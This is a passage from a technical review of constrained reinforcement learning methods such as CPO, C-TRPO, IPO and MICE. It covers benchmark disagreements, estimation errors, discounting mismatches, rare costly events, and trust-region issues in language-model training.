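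Other results differ widely between the two studies. IPO earned a reward of 1,535 with Hopper in the C-TRPO study and 186 in the CSPO study. PPO-Lagrangian earned 9.4 in Point Goal in the C-TRPO study and 21.8 in the CSPO study, at almost the same cost. These gaps are larger than many of the differences the studies use to rank methods. The C-TRPO study reports results for the last policy and the CSPO study reports an average over 100 epochs, but this is unlikely to explain the eightfold difference in IPO's reward.

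Each study was also run by people promoting one of the methods in it. This affects which settings get attention, though it doesn't make the results wrong. Belouadah and colleagues set the strength of CSPO's correction to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. IPO had one barrier setting for all nine tasks, although its developers had recommended searching for a suitable value. Its eight violations may therefore be due as much to that setting as to log barriers. Milosevic and colleagues kept C-TRPO's settings fixed across tasks, but they had chosen its barrier function partly because it did better in their experiments.

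The CSPO study used the same values for most settings across all methods, which favours the methods that happen to work well at those values. The ranking therefore partly measures how well each method performs with settings that were not chosen specifically for it.

Five seeds also leave a lot of uncertainty. In the C-TRPO study, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost on Hopper was 38.8, with a confidence interval from 14 to 75, so it could have been well within the limit or three times the limit. The choice of seeds can also change how methods rank. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* compares PPO-Lagrangian with a modified version on a car task, using three seeds at each of two training lengths. The modified version had the lower average cost, 34.7 against 36.1, but it was better in only four of the six matched pairs of runs, and its developers concluded that there was no detectable improvement.

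Both large comparisons summarise their runs with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. This stops one lucky run from inflating a method's reward, but it can hide a run that goes far over the cost limit. If five runs end with costs of 20, 21, 22, 23 and 90, the ordinary mean is 35.2 and the interquartile mean is 22. With a limit of 25, the method would count as safe despite the run that ended at 90.

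### Independent tests

Benchmarks that don't promote a new method are rarer. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven safe methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO, on eight simulated robot tasks. It runs the simulation on graphics processors, so training is up to 200 times faster than on comparable older benchmarks. This allowed 500 million steps per run, 50 times as many as in the two comparisons above, as well as ten seeds and a search over each method's settings.

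No method was best across the tasks. Tomilin and colleagues also found that the confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so five is a reasonable minimum. Their comparison leaves out CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO, so it doesn't show how those methods rank.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) extends the tests beyond robots. It runs eight OmniSafe methods, including CPO, P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO, on operations research problems.

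Coursey and colleagues provide a fairer test of CPO against Lagrangian methods, because they tuned each method separately for each environment. They compared their own new algorithms with CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID, so they had little reason to favor any of those three over the others. During training, the HalfCheetah and Ant robots lost legs and regained them, and a robot arm switched between tasks in which it had to avoid tipping over a coffee mug. The table gives the average total cost for each task in the sequence, over five seeds.

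| Environment | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged HalfCheetah | 496 | 831 | 577 |
| Damaged Ant | 886 | 1,010 | 801 |
| Robot arm with mug | 68,818 | 55,758 | 18,057 |

CPO did poorly in Safety Gym, but it had the lowest cost with HalfCheetah and the second lowest with Ant, at similar rewards. With the robot arm, it had the highest cost of the three methods but completed 85% of its attempts. PPO-Lagrangian and CPPO-PID had lower costs but completed only 12% and 1% of theirs.

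## Where approximation errors arise and how they grow

The guarantees for CPO and related methods assume exact returns, advantages and gradients, but implementations use estimates of all three. The table follows one CPO update from theory to code and gives error sizes from earlier examples or from the calculations below.

| What the code does | Example of the error | What makes it grow | Usual remedy |
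|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the states that the old policy visited | Predicted cost 1.76, true cost 1.94 | Larger policy changes, longer tasks | Smaller trust region |
| Treats cost as linear in the parameters | Predicted rise 0.20, surrogate rise 0.49 | Longer steps | Line search |
| Approximates the Fisher matrix and its inverse | Some components of the step 11 times too small | More parameters, uneven curvature | More data, more iterations |
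| Measures the cost return on one batch | Standard error 6.7, limit 25 | Variable or rare costs | Larger batches, safety margin |
| Learns cost values with a network | Estimate 4.5, true value 5 | Longer tasks | Correction of the critic |
| Discounts costs but limits an undiscounted total | Predicted change 10 times too small | Longer episodes | Same units throughout |

CPO's worst-case bound covers only the first row, and its line search deals with most of the second. Neither deals with the other cost errors.

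### Estimating the curvature

A policy network with 60 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs has about 8,200 parameters. If the code computes $H$ on a tenth of a 20,000-step batch, it uses 2,000 states. Each state adds curvature in at most two directions, one per output, so the estimated matrix has no curvature in about half of all directions, and nothing limits movement along them.

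The usual fix, called damping, adds a small constant to the diagonal of $H$. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) used 0.1 for CPO. In a direction with a true curvature of 0.01, damping raises the curvature to 0.11, so that component of $H^{-1}g$ is 11 times too small. In a direction with a curvature of 1, the component shrinks by only 9%.

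Stopping the conjugate gradient method early adds a further error. Let $\kappa$ be the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. After $k$ iterations, the remaining error is at most

$$2\left(\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\right)^k$$

times the initial one, measured in the geometry of $H$. At $\kappa = 100$, ten iterations reduce the error to 27% or less. At $\kappa = 10{,}000$ the formula gives 1.6, which guarantees nothing. Damping lowers $\kappa$, so the equations become easier to solve, but their solution is no longer the intended step.

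In CPO these errors mostly reduce reward or slow a recovery, because the line search still checks the new policy's surrogate cost, which PCPO does not do.

### A batch of 20 episodes

The *CSPO* comparison divided 10 million steps into 500 epochs, so each update used 20,000 steps, or 20 episodes of 1,000 steps. If the costs of individual episodes had a standard deviation of 30, the average over 20 episodes would have a standard error of $30/\sqrt{20} \approx 6.7$, more than a quarter of the cost limit of 25.

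If the errors are roughly normal, a policy with a true cost of 30 appears feasible in about 23% of batches. A policy with a true cost of 20 appears infeasible just as often, and C-TRPO would then start an unnecessary recovery. If the true slack is 5 but the measured slack is 1, IPO's multiplier is five times too large.

Reducing the standard error to 1 would take 900 episodes per update, which leaves only 11 updates in 10 million steps. A safety margin requires fewer episodes but lowers reward. A policy would need a true cost of about 14 to appear infeasible in only 5% of batches.

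The same noise distorts measurements of safety. If researchers compute cost regret from batch averages, a policy with a constant true cost of 20 accumulates a regret of about 440 over 500 epochs, even though its true cost stays below the limit. A policy exactly at the limit accumulates about 1,340. These figures are as large as many of the regrets in the C-TRPO comparison, so some of the differences between methods in that comparison may reflect how much their episode costs varied.

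### Cost critics that estimate too low

Random errors average out over many batches, but a critic can also err in the same direction every time. Gao and colleagues argue that cost critics tend to underestimate because the algorithm favours actions with low estimated costs. Suppose two actions both have a true remaining cost of 5, and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The lower estimate is 4 three times out of four and 6 otherwise, so it averages 4.5. If a critic learns from such minima, as in Q-learning, the underestimate passes back to earlier states and builds up.

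CPO's updates can favour actions whose cost the critic happens to underestimate, even though the critic is not trained on minima. Gao and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the critic's estimates with average costs over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low during training, both for CPO and for the improved Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. Favouring low estimates may not be the only cause, because a critic trained on past batches will also underestimate cost whenever the policy's cost is rising.

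Their remedy, MICE, keeps a memory of states in which the previous policy incurred a cost. It adds an "intrinsic" cost to states that resemble them:

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001,$$

where $l_i$ are the distances to the ten nearest stored states, after a random projection to fewer dimensions. Before normalisation, a state identical to all ten has an intrinsic cost of 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from each it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.1.

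The critic then learns from $c + \beta c^I$. The weight $\beta$ rises when the critic underestimates the cost observed along recent trajectories and falls when it overestimates that cost. Like cost shaping, this raises the predicted cost near danger, but the size of the increase depends on the critic's measured error.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with six seeds, 10 million steps and a cost limit of 25. They report fewer violations than CPO or the Lagrangian method at similar reward, and a critic bias close to zero. In the locomotion tasks, MICE stayed within the limit throughout training. Using the higher of two critics' cost estimates, which adapts a standard remedy for overestimated rewards, removed only part of the bias. Replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered the reward, and 5 led to more violations than 3, so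 the benefit does not come simply from raising the cost estimate everywhere.

The theory is weaker than these results. Gao and colleagues subtract the new policy's total intrinsic cost from CPO's worst-case bound, but their proof computes that total over the states the old policy visits. The same substitution causes the error in the first row of the table. The printed rule for $\beta$ also multiplies $\beta$ by $\gamma^n$ at the $n$th update, a factor of 0.007 by the 500th. The convergence proof requires the added cost to vanish, but that cost would vanish even if the bias remained.

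### Discounted predictions and undiscounted limits

The bounds apply to discounted cost, while benchmark limits usually apply to the undiscounted total for an episode. If a robot spends the first 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode in a hazard, at a cost of 1 per step, its discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 22. If it spends the last 25 steps there instead, its discounted cost is about 0.001. The undiscounted total is 25 in both cases.

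Most code reduces this discrepancy by weighting every recorded step equally, whereas the theory gives early steps more weight. The discount then affects only the weight of future rewards and costs in each advantage. A cost incurred 300 steps after an action is still discounted to 5% of its size.

Mixing discounted and undiscounted totals causes a larger error. Suppose the new policy's average cost advantage is 0.01 per step. The discounted formula multiplies this by $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$, giving a predicted rise of 1. If the effects of each action are short-lived, the undiscounted episode total rises by about 10. An algorithm that compares the discounted prediction with an undiscounted slack would therefore allow an increase ten times too large.

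Papers do not always make clear whether their cost limit applies to the discounted or the undiscounted total. Gao and colleagues describe their plotted costs as discounted and use a limit of 25. If the limit does apply to discounted costs, a robot could spend a quarter of its steps in hazards, instead of the 2.5% allowed by the usual undiscounted limit.

### How practical trust regions differ from their theory

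Two early studies compared TRPO and PPO with the theory behind them. *Are Deep Policy Gradient Algorithms Truly Policy Gradient Algorithms?* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) found that gradients estimated from batches of the usual size often agreed poorly with each other, and that PPO's probability ratios regularly left the clipping range. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of PPO's advantage over TRPO to coding details such as reward scaling and learning-rate schedules. The same details can affect any comparison between a constrained method built on PPO and one built on TRPO.

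Clipping also limits how much an action's probability can rise, and in absolute terms the limit is tighter for rare actions. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) analyses a choice between three actions in which the best has an initial probability of 0.2 and the second best 0.6. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the best action's probability can rise by at most 0.04 in one update, while the second best's can rise by 0.12. The expected probability of the best action falls to 0.176 after one update and to about 0.001 after six. The paper's remedy is to widen the clipping range for rare actions as far as a KL limit allows.

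This problem is worse for language models, which choose each token from a large vocabulary. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* compares two changes. In the first, a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, which is far outside the clipping range. In the second, a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, which is just inside it. If each is treated as a choice between that token and all others, the KL divergences are 0.0095 and 0.18. The first change would fit within a trust region of radius 0.01, while the second has a divergence 18 times that radius.

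To see which updates cause training to collapse, the same study trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Without a trust region, training collapsed despite very low learning rates. It became stable once the algorithm blocked updates that lowered the probability of a token in a poorly rewarded answer by at least 0.5. These updates made up at most about 0.5% of the total, so they would barely affect an average over all updates.

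A KL penalty does not always prevent collapse. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), training without importance ratios or clipping collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps, and a strong enough KL penalty prevented this. In another setting, with a penalty weight of 0.001, the reward still fell to zero around step 900.

### More parameters

Methods that use the Fisher matrix scale worst with network size. For a model with 8 billion parameters, a vector with one entry per parameter takes 32 GB at four bytes per entry. The conjugate gradient method keeps four such vectors, while Adam, the usual first-order optimiser, keeps two. If larger networks have more uneven curvature, conjugate gradient also needs more iterations.

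Milosevic and colleagues state that C-TRPO needs no more computation than CPO, but they give no timings. The nearest thing to a measured comparison is a report that EPO, a first-order method, trained in less than half the time CPO took. The computation that first-order methods need grows roughly as PPO's does.

For language models, even measuring the KL divergence can take a lot of memory. Li and colleagues compute it exactly without extra inference by storing the generating policy's scores for every possible token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 and two bytes per score, one response of 4,096 tokens takes 1.2 GB. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* describes the full calculation as needing too much memory to be practical. It either compares only the sampled token with all others or tracks the 20 most likely tokens, and both versions performed similarly. It also measures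 change from the probabilities recorded during generation instead of recomputing them, which reduces training computation by about 25%.

### Longer tasks

The surrogate's error grows with the length of the task. This affects CPO most because, unlike a Lagrangian method, it cannot correct a persistent error in the predicted cost.

Recent work on language models shows how errors build up over thousands of steps, although it concerns reward, not cost limits. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a bound that weights a change at each token in proportion to the number of tokens after it. In a long response, the first quarter carries 44% of the total weight and the last quarter 6%. The paper's algorithm therefore sets tighter limits on early tokens and keeps a running budget for the change so far. It had the best average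 scores on three years of a mathematics competition across the model sizes tested.

Clipping each token separately does not control this accumulation. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) notes that one action's ratio cannot correct for the change in the whole trajectory. *EPIC* (2026) instead clips the product of all ratios up to the current token. PPO already computes the necessary probabilities, so this needs no extra pass through the model.

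The old and new policies can also differ before any update. Li and colleagues explain that text generation and training usually run on separate programs that round numbers differently. In models that send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, a tiny rounding difference can change the choice of sub-networks and cut a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.001.

Li and colleagues drop a whole response from the gradient if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold. This stabilised training of an 8-billion-parameter model, where PPO's clipping had made the instability worse. But dropping a response does not bring the two policies closer together, so it does not restore the guarantee. The rule also drops long responses more often, because they have more tokens that could exceed the threshold.

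### Several limits at once

The next table compares one update of each method on the earlier two-parameter example with two limits, where the slack is 0.2 and the parameter changes may add up to at most 0.8. C-TRPO uses $x\log x$ and $\beta = 1$, P3O uses a weight of 4 and an exact trust region, and IPO takes a step of length 1 with $t = 20$.

| Method | Step | Reward gain | Slack left on each limit | What each further limit adds |
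|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | (−0.18, 0.98) | 3.38 | 0.38, 0 | A multiplier and a conjugate gradient solve |
| PCPO, original limit first | (0.10, 0.70) | 3.10 | 0.10, 0 | A projection |
| PCPO, new limit first | (0.20, 0.50) | 2.60 | 0, 0.10 | A projection |
| C-TRPO | (0.04, 0.64) | 2.68 | 0.16, 0.12 | A barrier term |
| P3O | (−0.18, 0.98) | 3.38 | 0.38, 0 | A penalty term |
| IPO | (0.56, 0.83) | 4.99 | −0.36, −0.59 | A barrier term |
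| CRPO | (0.60, 0.80) | 5.00 | −0.40, −0.60 | Another possible cost step |

P3O matches CPO because its penalty weight exceeds the true Lagrange multiplier of 3.16. C-TRPO adds a term $\beta_i\phi''(z_i)\,a_i a_i^\top$ to its matrix for each limit and still needs only one linear solve. CRPO's reward step violates both limits, and later steps have to correct the violations. The action-projection version of the Lyapunov method solves a small quadratic program for every action.

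Noise causes more trouble than the extra computation. If five independent costs each have a true value of 20, a limit of 25 and the sampling error above, at least one appears to exceed its limit in 73% of batches. This most affects methods with a separate recovery step, such as CPO, C-TRPO and CRPO, because one falsely detected violation can interrupt progress on the reward. FOCOPS and CUP need a learned multiplier for each limit, and each multiplier has its own lag. Theoretical guarantees also weaken, most severely for LB-SGD, whose guaranteed slack shrinks exponentially with the number of limits.

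### Rare costly events

Suppose one episode in 50 has an accident with a cost of 100, and the limit on average cost per episode is 1. The true average is 2, twice the limit. About 67% of 20-episode batches contain no accident, so their measured average cost is zero. A batch with one accident has a measured average of 5. Estimating the accident rate to within 10% (one standard error) takes 4,900 episodes, or 4.9 million steps if each episode has 1,000.

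CPO performs badly when most batches contain no accidents, because it recalculates its multiplier from each batch. Its updates favor reward after most batches and overcorrect for accidents after the rest. Barrier methods have a similar problem, since the barrier is weakest after a batch without accidents. Lagrangian methods carry the multiplier over from one update to the next. It falls by $\alpha$ after a batch with no accidents and rises by $4\alpha$ after a batch with one, so on average it rises while the policy remains over the limit.

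A replay buffer like CVPO's also preserves rare events. MICE's memory holds only unsafe states from the previous iteration, so it would be empty after a batch with no unsafe states. For uses such as autonomous driving, where collecting unsafe experience is impractical, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data.
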